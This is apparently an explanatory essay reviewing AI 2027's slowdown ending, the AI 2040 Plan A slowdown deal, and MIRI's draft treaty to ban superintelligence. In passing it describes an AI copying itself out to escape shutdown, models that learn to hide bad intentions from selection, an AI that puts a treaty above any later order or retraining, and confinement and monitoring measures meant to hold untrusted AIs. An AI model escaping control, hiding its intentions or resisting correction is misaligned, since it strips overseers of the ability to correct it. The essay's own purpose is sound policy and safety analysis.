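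*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes what a more accountable version might look like. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say whether the US government should take over AGI development, but proposes that if it did, Congress should give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or block major decisions, including the training of new models. The project would have a formal channel for dissent. It would also plan from the start how to use a decisive advantage without violence and without taking away rival countries' sovereignty. If that proved impossible, the project should turn to diplomacy. These rules would still have allowed the President to build Safer-4, but would have ruled out a secret plan to replace the Chinese government.

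### Two futures for the committee

The story ends without settling whether the committee stays in charge. An appendix called "So who rules the future?" argues that the arrangement is unstable, because people will eventually notice that a small group controls the AIs and demand that the group hand control to democratic institutions. The committee will then have to either give up its power or use the AIs to end democracy. The appendix describes both outcomes as plausible and gives no odds.

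The committee could lose control if its members disagreed. Some might want to spread power more widely, and could go to Congress or the newspapers if their colleagues plotted against democracy. Congress could do nothing against a united committee with every AI on its side. But if the committee were divided, no faction could use the AIs for itself, so Congress would have real influence and could demand control for itself. That would still leave a few hundred people in charge, but a larger group is more likely to include people who care about those outside it, so power might continue to spread until it returned to the public.

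Other members might prefer to keep their power. They could remove their opponents or buy them off with a slightly larger share of it. Some might also be afraid to step down, since superintelligent investigators could uncover crimes they committed while gaining power. Safer-4's successors could offer them an unusually safe route to permanent rule. It might involve no violence, and might even look democratic if the AI could steer public opinion towards what the committee wanted. AI 2027 predicts that the committee could then lock in its power indefinitely.

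According to the appendix, the committee members would probably have fought over this in 2028, and by 2030 they would know who had won, even if nobody else did. The group would consider democracy subverted if the committee lied to hide its power and permanently denied people access to honest superintelligent AI. Some warning signs are already present in 2029, when the government runs a superintelligent surveillance system and the AI adviser on everyone's phone tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics". In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander later summarized the two endings as "oligarchy or extinction", which suggests that he expects the committee to keep its power.

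Even the better outcome, in which the committee hands its power to Congress and Congress shares it with the voters, would be only a partial repair, because those voters would be American and the world government would still be under American control. The treaty is also locked in by design, however the struggle inside the committee turns out. Consensus-1 puts the treaty ahead of any later order and any attempt to retrain it, so neither a future American government nor a democratic Chinese one could take back the share of space that belongs to a misaligned AI.

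### A best guess, with luck included

The AI Futures Project presents the slowdown ending as its best guess at how humans might keep control from a bad starting point, not as a plan. It attributes the result to "luck, rude awakenings, pivots", intense work on alignment, and virtuous people winning power struggles. It endorses the vote to slow down, but says its policy recommendations will be "quite different" from the rest of the branch.

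The American victory in this ending reflects a prediction, not a judgment about what would be right. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, predicts that the country with the best superintelligence will dominate unless the others get a deal or go to war. *Why America Wins* states that the group is most concerned about misalignment and would be happiest if the United States and China stopped racing and agreed on an international framework. In 2026, *AI 2040* recommended a verified slowdown with China.

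*Why America Wins* also advises people who want to win to enforce chip export controls above everything else. It argues that spending a few hundred million dollars on enforcement could decide whether America or China dominates the future. The AI Futures Project presents this as a second choice for readers who care more about the arms race than about alignment, but an official could follow the advice and ignore the group's stated preference.

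The group also wrote the branch because it believes that many people, most notably at OpenAI and Anthropic, are aiming for something like this ending, or even for the race ending with an AI that happens to be aligned. It wants those companies to publish their own scenarios of success, even if they are only ten pages long. The branch is partly a challenge to AI companies. If they expect to build superintelligence first and use it well, they should be able to say who would give it orders and what would happen to China.

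### How much luck does the ending need?

In a MIRI series where researchers speak for themselves, Max Harms calls the slowdown branch "an exercise in hope". He doesn't object to such exercises if they are clearly labeled, but he thinks this one is even less realistic than its authors do.

He starts with Agent-4, which waits in its data centre until OpenBrain shuts it down. He argues that an AI that capable would foresee the danger, not least because it would have read *AI 2027*, and that it would copy itself elsewhere in advance and prepare to retaliate. He also doubts that political leaders would understand the problem. They are used to managing people, so they would probably ask for better oversight of the AI they had, when they needed a different kind of AI.

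Another objection concerns how OpenBrain gets an aligned model. The company trains many versions, reads their thoughts, finds out what is wrong with them and adjusts the training until the thoughts match the Spec. Harms approves of keeping the reasoning readable, but he warns that selecting models this way is still what he calls "The Most Forbidden Technique". Developers who keep only the models that look safe may end up with one that has learned to hide its bad intentions. Safer-2 oversees Safer-3, which designs Safer-4, so if Safer-2 only seemed aligned, the slowdown ending would turn into the race ending.

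Harms also finds the politics too smooth. He expects that if either country returned to an older model, it would fall behind the other. If both paused, he thinks enthusiasts would take the models to a third country and continue there. He thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve. He also expects President Trump to seek a third term, which would cause deep political divisions, and he sees nothing in the scenario that would stop the political system from breaking apart.

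The political objections to this ending are more damaging than the technical ones, because the AI Futures Project already concedes that its technical assumptions are optimistic. The ending involves very little cooperation between the US and Chinese governments but a remarkable amount among Americans. Rival companies merge without a lawsuit, ambitious people let their colleagues read their conversations, and a president with a superintelligence at his disposal permits a fair election. If any of these things didn't happen, the scenario might end in dictatorship even with a perfectly aligned AI.

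### Did readers take it as a warning about China?

Some critics worry more about how people read the ending than about whether it could happen. Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

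One critic concluded from this that the scenario had failed in its purpose. AI 2027 was meant to warn people about unsafe AI, but much of its drama comes from a contest with China, which is what many readers remember. In the slowdown ending, the American AI becomes aligned and the Chinese one does not, so an American victory is also the safe outcome. A reader could reasonably conclude that the most important question is who builds superintelligence first. The same critic notes that the merger greatly benefits the leading company, because the government closes down its competitors and gives it their staff and chips.

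The scenario does explain why the Chinese AI is misaligned. China is behind, has fewer alignment experts and can't risk slowing down, so it picks a method that won't delay it much and hopes it works. In the race ending, an American AI also kills everyone, which hardly supports the idea that an American lead is enough. And American officials had worried about competition with China for years before *AI 2027* appeared, so Vance's answer can't show that he got this fear from the scenario. It might even be progress that he considered a pause at all. But the criticism is right about the slowdown branch, which never shows China slowing down successfully, building an aligned AI or keeping its side of an honest agreement.

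Sergey's *LessDoom*, a response published the day after the scenario, makes nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks the scenario makes slowing down look less risky than it is, because it leaves out the ending in which America slows down and Chinese companies win. This isn't entirely fair, since OpenBrain does lose its lead. But it regains the lead by taking over its American competitors' computing power, which it could do only once. The scenario doesn't show what would happen if the merger failed or the alignment work took two years instead of three months. One of Sergey's readers replied that who wins matters only if the winner's AI is aligned, and that a country that slows down also gives its rival room to do so. Neither point addresses what a president should do if the rival carries on, which is the case Sergey wanted to see.

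The Chinese Communist Party loses power in the slowdown ending, so Chinese readers had their own reasons to be cautious about it. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that most coverage came from individual bloggers, video creators and forums. Some of it was sanitised, probably because the writers feared losing their accounts or worse.

### Can a disclaimer undo a happy ending?

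The AI Futures Project states on the scenario's website that *AI 2027* is "not a recommendation or exhortation". Sergey predicted that most people would ignore such statements, because the scenario offers two paths, one to abundance and democracy and the other to extinction. Another critic made the same point about the website's design, which has readers choose between a green button for the slowdown and a red one for the race. The scenario is also concrete enough for an official to act on, since it specifies which law the President should use, how much compute he should move and who should sit on the committee. On this view, it works as a proposal to centralise American AI and bring in outside oversight, even though the AI Futures Project never intended it as one.

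The disclaimers explain what the AI Futures Project believes, but they don't determine what readers learn from the ending. Readers see a merger, a secret treaty and a coup lead to prosperity, and many will never open the appendices that contain the warnings.

The group could have avoided much of this by separating the decision it endorses from the ones it doesn't. The slowdown branch combines the October vote with the merger, rule by the committee, and the President's decision to defeat China. A third branch could have started from the same vote and had Washington accept the mutual slowdown that China wanted in December.

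## AI 2040: Plan A, a verified slowdown agreed with China

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Daniel Kokotajlo and three colleagues, which describes the ending the group recommends. In it, the American president proposes a mutual slowdown, whereas in *AI 2027* China asks for one and the president refuses. The United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than in 2030, as it would have without the agreement.

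The group puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded that month, Kokotajlo estimates that even with the plan in place, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

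### The premise and the other plans

The scenario assumes that the American government chooses well, while every other government acts in its own interest. When a host on a Lawfare podcast teased Kokotajlo about this convenient assumption, he replied that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable once someone examines in detail what carrying them out would involve. The group calls this kind of examination "scenario scrutiny". It can show whether a plan would work if a government adopted it, but not whether any government would adopt it. The day after AI 2040 appeared, Larsen wrote that nobody had publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth, and invited others to try.

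The scenario also sketches four other courses the United States could take. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, summarises the five roughly as follows:

- Plan A: make a deal with China to slow down together.
- Plan B: sabotage China's and other rivals' projects to buy time.
- Plan C: spend the American lead on safety, much as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.
- Plan D: race to superintelligence.
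- Plan S: shut it all down.

The group takes Plan S seriously but fears that such a halt wouldn't last.

### Finding and inspecting the chips

The agreement starts with a temporary pause. According to *Executive summary*, a short outline of the plan, each country declares its computing infrastructure and stops training new models, and the governments then negotiate the rules for resuming training.

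Neither side trusts the other, so the rules have to work even if both are trying to cheat. Astral Codex Ten explains that inspectors from both countries would watch the chip designers and factories to make sure that new chips go only to licensed buyers. They would find most existing chips in large data centres and use sales records to trace many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% that a determined cheater might keep.

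The governments would move the chips they found into licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each side could inspect the other's whitesites, and monitoring equipment would show what the chips were doing. AI 2040 estimates that engineers could have this equipment ready in one to two years. It would cost several billion dollars at first and then add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, also concluded that if governments made a serious effort, they could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. One scheme it describes would put special-purpose monitoring hardware in each data centre and send sensitive records to a facility, checked by both sides, that could analyse them without revealing their contents.

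*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a design in more detail. Devices on the network cables record the data that passes between machines, and the operator commits to those records so that it can't alter them later. Inspectors then pick some at random and rerun the computations on isolated computers to see whether the results match. The design doesn't require either country to trust chips that the other built. Inspectors can also detect cheating by checking only a small share of the records. If 1% of the records were false and inspectors checked 500 at random, they would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99^500).

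A scheme like this can catch cheating inside a declared data centre but can't find chips that never arrived there, so the missing 1.5% remains a problem.

### Public research under a shared ceiling

When training resumes, the same companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, build the models. But they have to publish what happens in their research data centres, including their model designs, training methods and alignment work. Outsiders can then spot dangerous practices, as well as values that a company has secretly trained into its AI, and companies that are behind can catch up. Companies don't publish the most advanced models themselves, because the plan bans new ones that anyone can download and run.

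The two governments also set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, quotes an example from 2031. A Chinese company discovers a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. This would be very valuable, but a model that learned after its safety tests could pick up abilities the testers never saw. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The dispute reaches the American president, who calls Xi Jinping, and after a shouting match both countries ban the technique.

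The AI Futures Project wants most progress to come from extra chips rather than better algorithms, because inspectors can count chips, while a secret project can copy an algorithm. But the plan also requires companies to publish their research, which could help such a project. In the AI Futures Project's launch thread, one commenter argued that a sufficiently efficient algorithm could make superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict the spread of such discoveries instead. Another participant objected that if only the American and Chinese governments knew about the algorithm, each could use it without the other noticing. The group added that limits on researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

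Publication might also slow research, because a company gains less from a discovery it has to give away. But academics publish their discoveries without being paid for them, and many researchers prefer to work where they can publish too. When a podcast host raised this objection, Dean accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

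A slowdown creates its own danger because the world keeps building chips during it. Kokotajlo thinks that if the deal collapsed, developers might restart the race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before, and that an intelligence explosion would then be faster than if there had never been a deal.

The plan therefore makes the new compute easy to destroy. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. If one side broke the agreement and began to race, the two would destroy each other's new data centres and end up with roughly the compute they had before the deal. The idea resembles MAIM, except that both countries agree to be vulnerable. Hendrycks complained in the comments on the AI Futures Project's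 post that the scenario should have credited MAIM.

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that making data centres vulnerable could lead to war rather than prevent it. Data centres in Mongolia would be valuable and defenceless, so a frightened government might act before it knew whether an alarm was false. A government with nuclear missiles on a submarine can wait to find out, because the missiles would survive a first strike.

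*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect missiles in flight, but the warning of an AI breakout might be an argument among experts. Governments might also use the threat for other purposes. If the Chinese economy relied less on AI than the American one, China could gain an advantage by destroying both countries' data centres.

The threat also becomes less believable as the plan succeeds. In the plan's first year, losing the new data centres would mostly hurt AI companies. By the late 2030s AI does nearly all the work in the economy, so a president who used a kill switch over a minor violation would invite China to ruin the United States. The two governments would need smaller punishments for smaller offences, as nuclear powers do.

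### How long the deal can safely last

Suppose China hides 1.5% of its chips and uses them to develop a military AI. If research speed depended only on compute, work that would take all of China's chips one year would take the hidden ones 67 years. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would need much less time, somewhat more than a decade, to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

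A simple calculation overstates the delay because the secret researchers could also use everyone else's published discoveries. But a commenter in the AI Futures Project's launch thread pointed out that AI chips mostly fail after about five years, and a secret project would struggle to replace them.

A radically better design for AI might also need very little compute. One reply in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* was that such leaps seem rare, and that Plan A doesn't obviously put more effort into finding them. That is less reassuring for the scenario's later years, when billions of expert-level AIs are at work. The plan tries to limit this danger by making publicly available AIs bad at AI research.

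Astral Codex Ten gives other reasons to hurry. Treaties break down. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before expiring in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Once a university laboratory could train a dangerous AI, inspectors could not find every computer capable of it. A long delay would also leave people exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics that better AI might help prevent. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, concludes that the world should finish what it wants to do within a decade or two.

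If nobody has solved alignment in time, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely, according to 80,000 Hours. But a hidden project becomes dangerous after about a decade, so the scenario relies on better detection to keep a longer pause safe. By 2040, lie detectors and AI tools that can inspect private records without revealing them have made governments very confident that no secret project exists. If those tools didn't work, the two governments would have to choose between accepting an AI they couldn't trust and staying in a deal that was no longer safe.

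### The 2030s and the handover

Life still changes quickly for most people during the slowdown. Companies build AIs as good as the best human experts by the mid-2030s, and the governments halt progress at that level. American economic growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The government pays everyone a citizen's dividend tied to compute production. It rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices.

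Growth this fast could upset the balance between the two countries. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, after ten years the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than at the start. The governments therefore limit growth to one doubling a year and keep the fastest-growing industries in special zones that both sides monitor.

Meanwhile, the AIs work on alignment. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain needed about three months to produce an aligned model. Kokotajlo now dismisses the idea that anyone could solve the problem so quickly. He thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than ten years, but a billion aligned AIs thinking 100 times as fast as humans might solve it in a few years.

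The researchers have to use AIs they don't fully trust to develop ones they can trust with this work. At this stage, Plan A relies mainly on confinement. The data centres' network connections are deliberately so slow that copying an AI out would take decades. Guards search visitors for storage devices, and AIs built by other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. The group doesn't think this would hold a superintelligence, so it wants to stop at expert level until researchers have something better. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that the plan would be enough. He thinks people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead, although the evidence they gathered might persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S.

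Around 2040, once experts are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Humans still make ordinary policy, but the AIs have the final say on ultimate security decisions. If a president attempted a coup or wanted to launch nuclear weapons for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse.

This is because the deal can last only while leaders choose to keep it, and any of them might cheat, start a war or seize power. The handover takes that choice away from them before the deal can fail.

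In the scenario, the AIs begin an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. Alexander says this is only for the sake of the story. If aligned AIs said that building superintelligence safely would take until 2100, he would let them wait.

"AI 2040: Plan A" leaves the division of space out of its main text because the AI Futures Project worried that it would seem too strange to policymakers in Washington. In the supplementary material, people receive tradable tickets for shares of the reachable universe, subject to rules against slavery and torture. One commenter on the group's post worried that believers would tell their AIs to keep them faithful to a religion for ever. Another asked why humanity wouldn't first use superintelligence to work out what an ideal civilisation would look like. The group agreed that people should mostly leave such questions to the AIs, but said it had wanted to give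 readers something concrete. It also admitted that it should have thought more carefully about how to make AIs good at philosophy.

### A tie between two powers

Power is more widely spread in Plan A than in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where the Oversight Committee holds it. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each government regulates its own companies, and there is no global regulator. But the United States and China make the most important decisions, and inspections backed by the threat of destruction restrain both countries.

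The AI Futures Project expects the United States to be well ahead of China in 2029, so the deal saves China from probable defeat and gives it what Alexander calls an "enforced tie". The United States gives up the chance of dominance. By the measure RAND used for its eight futures, the deal would be a gain for America's adversaries, even though Americans become enormously rich and AI is less likely to kill them.

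Other countries get benefits but little influence. They agree to follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it produces. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and calls their inclusion a nice gesture rather than a necessity. In the scenario, governments ban a training method when most nations think it unsafe, but they weight each nation's view "by bargaining clout". A middle power with few chips would have very little clout. Taiwan might have more because of its chip factories, but Alexander expects the two big powers to control such places tightly.

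Each country either trains its own values into its AIs or lets companies and individuals choose the values, and the AIs bargain with each other over any conflicts. The research is public, so outsiders would know if a government trained its AIs to be loyal to its ruler, but they wouldn't necessarily be able to stop it.

American voters have some say in the deal, because AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. Chinese citizens have none, and people in most other countries have to accept terms negotiated by two governments.

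Until 2040, either side can leave the agreement and return roughly to where it started. The handover is much harder to undo, since AIs that can stop a president from misusing nuclear weapons could also stop a president from taking the weapons back. An alternative is to make the AIs "corrigible", meaning they accept correction from humans. But somebody would have to decide which humans could correct them, and would then hold the power that the handover was supposed to keep from any person or group.

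### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

President Trump turned down cooperation with China on AI safety in October 2026. The scenario assumes a wiser American government, so his refusal doesn't contradict it, but it does suggest how heavily the scenario depends on that assumption. One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post suggested that even a government convinced of the danger would depart from the scenario, probably by taking over the AI companies, which are unpopular with voters, rather than leaving such a dangerous technology in private hands.

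Doubts about China test the plan more directly, because the group set out to make China's behaviour believable. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China would think it was losing. It estimates the American lead in AI at about eight months, while China leads in batteries, solar panels, electricity production and industrial robots. If China sees itself as a rising power and doesn't expect to lose, it might not accept foreign inspectors and kill switches.

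The group replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is behind usually does. But this depends on each government recognising its own position. If both expected to win, neither would sign, and if both could see who was ahead, the leader would want better terms. Some critics Mowshowitz quotes think China would accept equality but not permanent inferiority, while America would insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz admits there may be no terms that both would accept today. He expects a crisis could change this, just as the pandemic soon led governments to adopt lockdowns and cash payments that had seemed unthinkable in January 2020.

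The plan also needs Canada and Mongolia to agree. The scenario assumes that only America is unusually wise, so it's fair to ask how Canadians would really behave. One critic couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, particularly if Canada was chosen because it made a convenient target. Mowshowitz thinks enough money would persuade them. If it didn't, America and China could still rely on kill switches, although each would have to believe that the other hadn't found a way to disable them.

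Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who advised the group on the scenario, disputes that the two countries are bound to race. He expects AI to cause so much disruption at home that both governments become cautious anyway, and he worries that people who treat a race as inevitable will help to start one. Mowshowitz replies that officials in Washington already think in terms of a race and would dismiss a scenario that ignored it. Kokotajlo has since moved some way towards Ngo's position and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

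### Bargaining and privacy

The 2031 dispute over continual learning ends in a ban only because the two leaders threaten each other until they agree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* identifies the lack of a process for settling such disputes as the plan's biggest gap. Agreements usually include one, as the World Trade Organization's do. Plan A explains in detail how each country could destroy the other's data centres, but says almost nothing about what they should do before resorting to that. Any tie-breaking rule that suited one country would probably be unacceptable to the other.

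The AI Futures Project replied that its members had debated how much structure to include. They would welcome a better procedure, but thought that even inspections and case-by-case bargaining would be much better than the present situation. That may be true once the agreement is running, but getting governments to sign it would still be difficult. Before putting much of the economy within a rival's reach, a leader will want to know how the two countries would handle an ordinary disagreement.

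The same critique warns about surveillance, because inspectors need to see what data centres are doing and by the 2030s people use AI for nearly everything. The plan limits how much AI can run worldwide without records of what users ask it. It guarantees this privacy on the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, provides a weaker, probabilistic version on up to 100 million, and allows up to 100 billion without this privacy. The fully protected part is about a millionth of the total. The two governments would also have little reason to enforce each other's privacy rules, because breaking them wouldn't threaten the balance between the two countries.

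The group answered that the plan would still work with far more private computing, and that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, where fewer companies and countries would control the best AI. This is a reasonable defence of Plan A against the other plans, but citizens would still have to rely on their governments not to read records that the agreement makes available.

### Ngo on mixing hope with forecast

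Ngo calls Plan A an "optimistic forecast". Readers can't easily tell whether an event is there because the authors want it or because they think it's the best realistic outcome. The most important example is the handover to AI in 2040. Ngo would prefer a much slower one, since ordinary people could hardly understand and consent to such a change in the two or three years the scenario allows. He advised the authors to remove the dates of events after the deal, because many people will hear only that safety researchers want AI to take charge by 2040.

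Mowshowitz agrees that a slower handover would be better, and says the authors do too. He defends the dates, arguing that a story has to follow one path and that critics would mock a forecast without dates. Larsen has pointed to a supplement that separates the hopeful parts from the realistic ones.

The supplement helps careful readers, but Ngo's complaint is about less careful ones. The AI Futures Project had the same problem with *AI 2027*, when many readers mistook its best guess at survival for a recommendation. This time the group does recommend the main plan, so the confusion does less harm. But a politician who supports the inspections could still think they must be adopted together with the handover. Governments could adopt one without the other, at least until the deal began to break down.

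### What inspectors can't check

*What Plan A Cannot Verify* accepts that the monitoring might work and asks what people would do with the results. In the scenario's appendix on how the plan could fail, the equipment usually works, but the people responsible explain away the evidence. Regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee, officials approve a dangerous model because they want their project to succeed, or a leader decides it is time to push ahead and dares everyone else to intervene.

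Plan A's supporters could reply that it relies on incentives rather than good character, since a country that cheats will lose its data centres. The critic concedes that this works for the agreement on compute, but it works less well when nobody thinks they are cheating. If American and Chinese officials both approve an unsafe model in good faith, neither has a reason to punish the other, and the threat of destroying data centres has no effect. In *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, the critic suggests adding a standard of behaviour for decision-makers.

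A commenter in the AI Futures Project's launch thread imagined how this might happen without any villain. An Indian company publishes a technique that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Some academics suspect it also makes the AI smarter, but the American regulator has only 200 staff and is busy with complaints that a European AI is biased against minorities and that an ocean data centre harms fish. By the time the regulator contacts its Indian counterpart, other companies have copied the technique. A month later, tests suggest the models may have become slightly more inclined to scheme. The president could demand that everyone stop using the technique, but he is busy with a dispute over AI's part in a war in the Middle East. He would also have to persuade other leaders that this matters more than an earlier rise in a bias score, which they had protested loudly and then decided wasn't worth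 a fight.

The commenter concluded that governments would do better to control chips and factories than to judge every new algorithm, because a physical limit doesn't depend on busy officials noticing a small change in time. Plan A does control chips, but it also lets their number grow enormously and relies on regulators to decide which uses are safe. AI advisers might help regulators keep up, but until alignment is solved, regulators couldn't fully trust those advisers to judge whether the next AI is safe.

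## A ban on superintelligence as the good ending

Plan A delays superintelligence and then builds it. Some AI-safety researchers think a good outcome, for now, is one without superintelligence. The AI Futures Project calls this option Plan S. The most detailed version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty of fifteen articles by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI.

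*The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Governments could support the treaty without sharing that view. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a ban, because governments already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely.

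The ban would have to cover every country. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* points out that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

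### Limits on training and research

Nobody can reliably predict an AI's capabilities before it is trained, so the treaty limits how much computation can be used in training.

| Size of training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers submit their code and data, use only approved techniques, and need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
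| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

The ceiling is about a twentieth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above it in mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 FLOP. Officials could grant exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

A cap on computation would soon lose its effect if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could achieve with 10^22 FLOP what had taken 10^24, and could do so without seeking permission. Single inventions can also cut the requirement suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced it to about a seventh.

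The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Scientists could still develop AI for particular tasks, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. They admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, which would make it much harder to detect.

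### Finding and watching the chips

Members would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, the higher limit. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass that limit in less than three hours.

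Inspectors would therefore start with the largest sites. They would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. An H100 chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so a large data centre needs transmission lines that satellites can spot. Inspectors might even visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody has secretly converted them into data centres.

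For smaller clusters, governments would rely on sales records, interviews, informants and sting operations. The treaty gives members 120 days to find them all, but by the estimate in one of its appendices, finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips would take two years. Smuggling makes the job harder. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025.

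Inspectors at a declared facility would have to distinguish training new models from running existing ones. Training requires chips to exchange far more data, so slow network cables can prevent it while still allowing existing models to run. If inspectors still couldn't tell which was happening, the operator would have to switch off the chips.

A ban on superintelligence only works while existing models are fairly harmless. A model that can do AI research might help create superintelligence without a large training run, so inspectors would have to check what people were using it for. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models probably couldn't contribute much to such research. They warn that the longer governments wait, the more intrusive inspections will have to be, and that they may become impossible.

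### Catching and punishing violations

A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. It could also request a surprise inspection, which the host would have to allow within 24 hours of approval. Penalties would range from closer monitoring to sanctions and the loss of hardware. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb facilities in any country to stop work on superintelligence, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was over, and couldn't use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government.

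The treaty's weak point is its process for approving inspections. The treaty is run by an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, and the council can act only when both agree. Either country could therefore block an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory, or stop the council from finding it in breach.

Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by having both countries run their own intelligence operations, with full access to everything the treaty's inspectors learn. But if American spies found a secret laboratory in China and Beijing denied it existed, the United States would have to tolerate the laboratory, apply pressure from outside the council, leave the treaty or attack. The MIRI treaty has much better monitoring than the one in RAND's "Corked Bottle", but no reliable way to settle a dispute between its two most powerful members.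 Between them, the ban ultimately depends on a threat much like MAIM's, though with clearer limits and better information.

### What the United States and China would each keep

No other detailed proposal from AI-safety researchers is so clearly designed to end without an American victory. Both countries would keep their existing models, their chips and a veto over changes to the treaty. Companies could still own their data centres and sell access to AI.

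| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Keeps its best existing models but can't build better general-purpose ones | Keeps its existing models but can't train new ones to match the best American ones |
| Chips | Keeps its larger stock and can veto sales of chip-making machines to China | Keeps its own stock and can normally buy more, under monitoring |
| Main sacrifice | Its chance to turn a lead into dominance | Its chance to catch up or overtake |
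| Main gain | China can't overtake it | The American lead can't become decisive |

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would stop the American technological lead from growing and make it much less useful, though they describe it as giving up the lead. The best American models would remain in service, and China couldn't legally train models above the treaty's ceiling to match them. The ban on research into chip manufacturing might also keep China behind the United States and its allies. A Chinese government that expects to catch up could see the treaty as a way to keep China second, while an American government that expects to win would see it as giving up a victory.

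Other countries would have much less influence. The council could admit new members, but until it did, two governments could amend the treaty for everyone. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and could face attack if they tried to build superintelligence. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters. Others could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work.

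### The costs its authors accept

Scher and colleagues concede that a ban would deprive people of the benefits of more capable AI and hurt AI companies and financial markets. Exemptions for specialised systems would reduce the loss, but nobody can say which discoveries would have needed a more capable general model. To protect everyone else, the ban could deny some patients a cure that such a model would have found.

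Inspections could leak commercial and military secrets, so the treaty would let officials examine training data only under supervision and forbid them to take storage devices out of the building. Military and intelligence sites could have less intrusive checks. That would make the treaty easier for armed forces to accept, but rivals might suspect those sites were the best place to hide a forbidden project.

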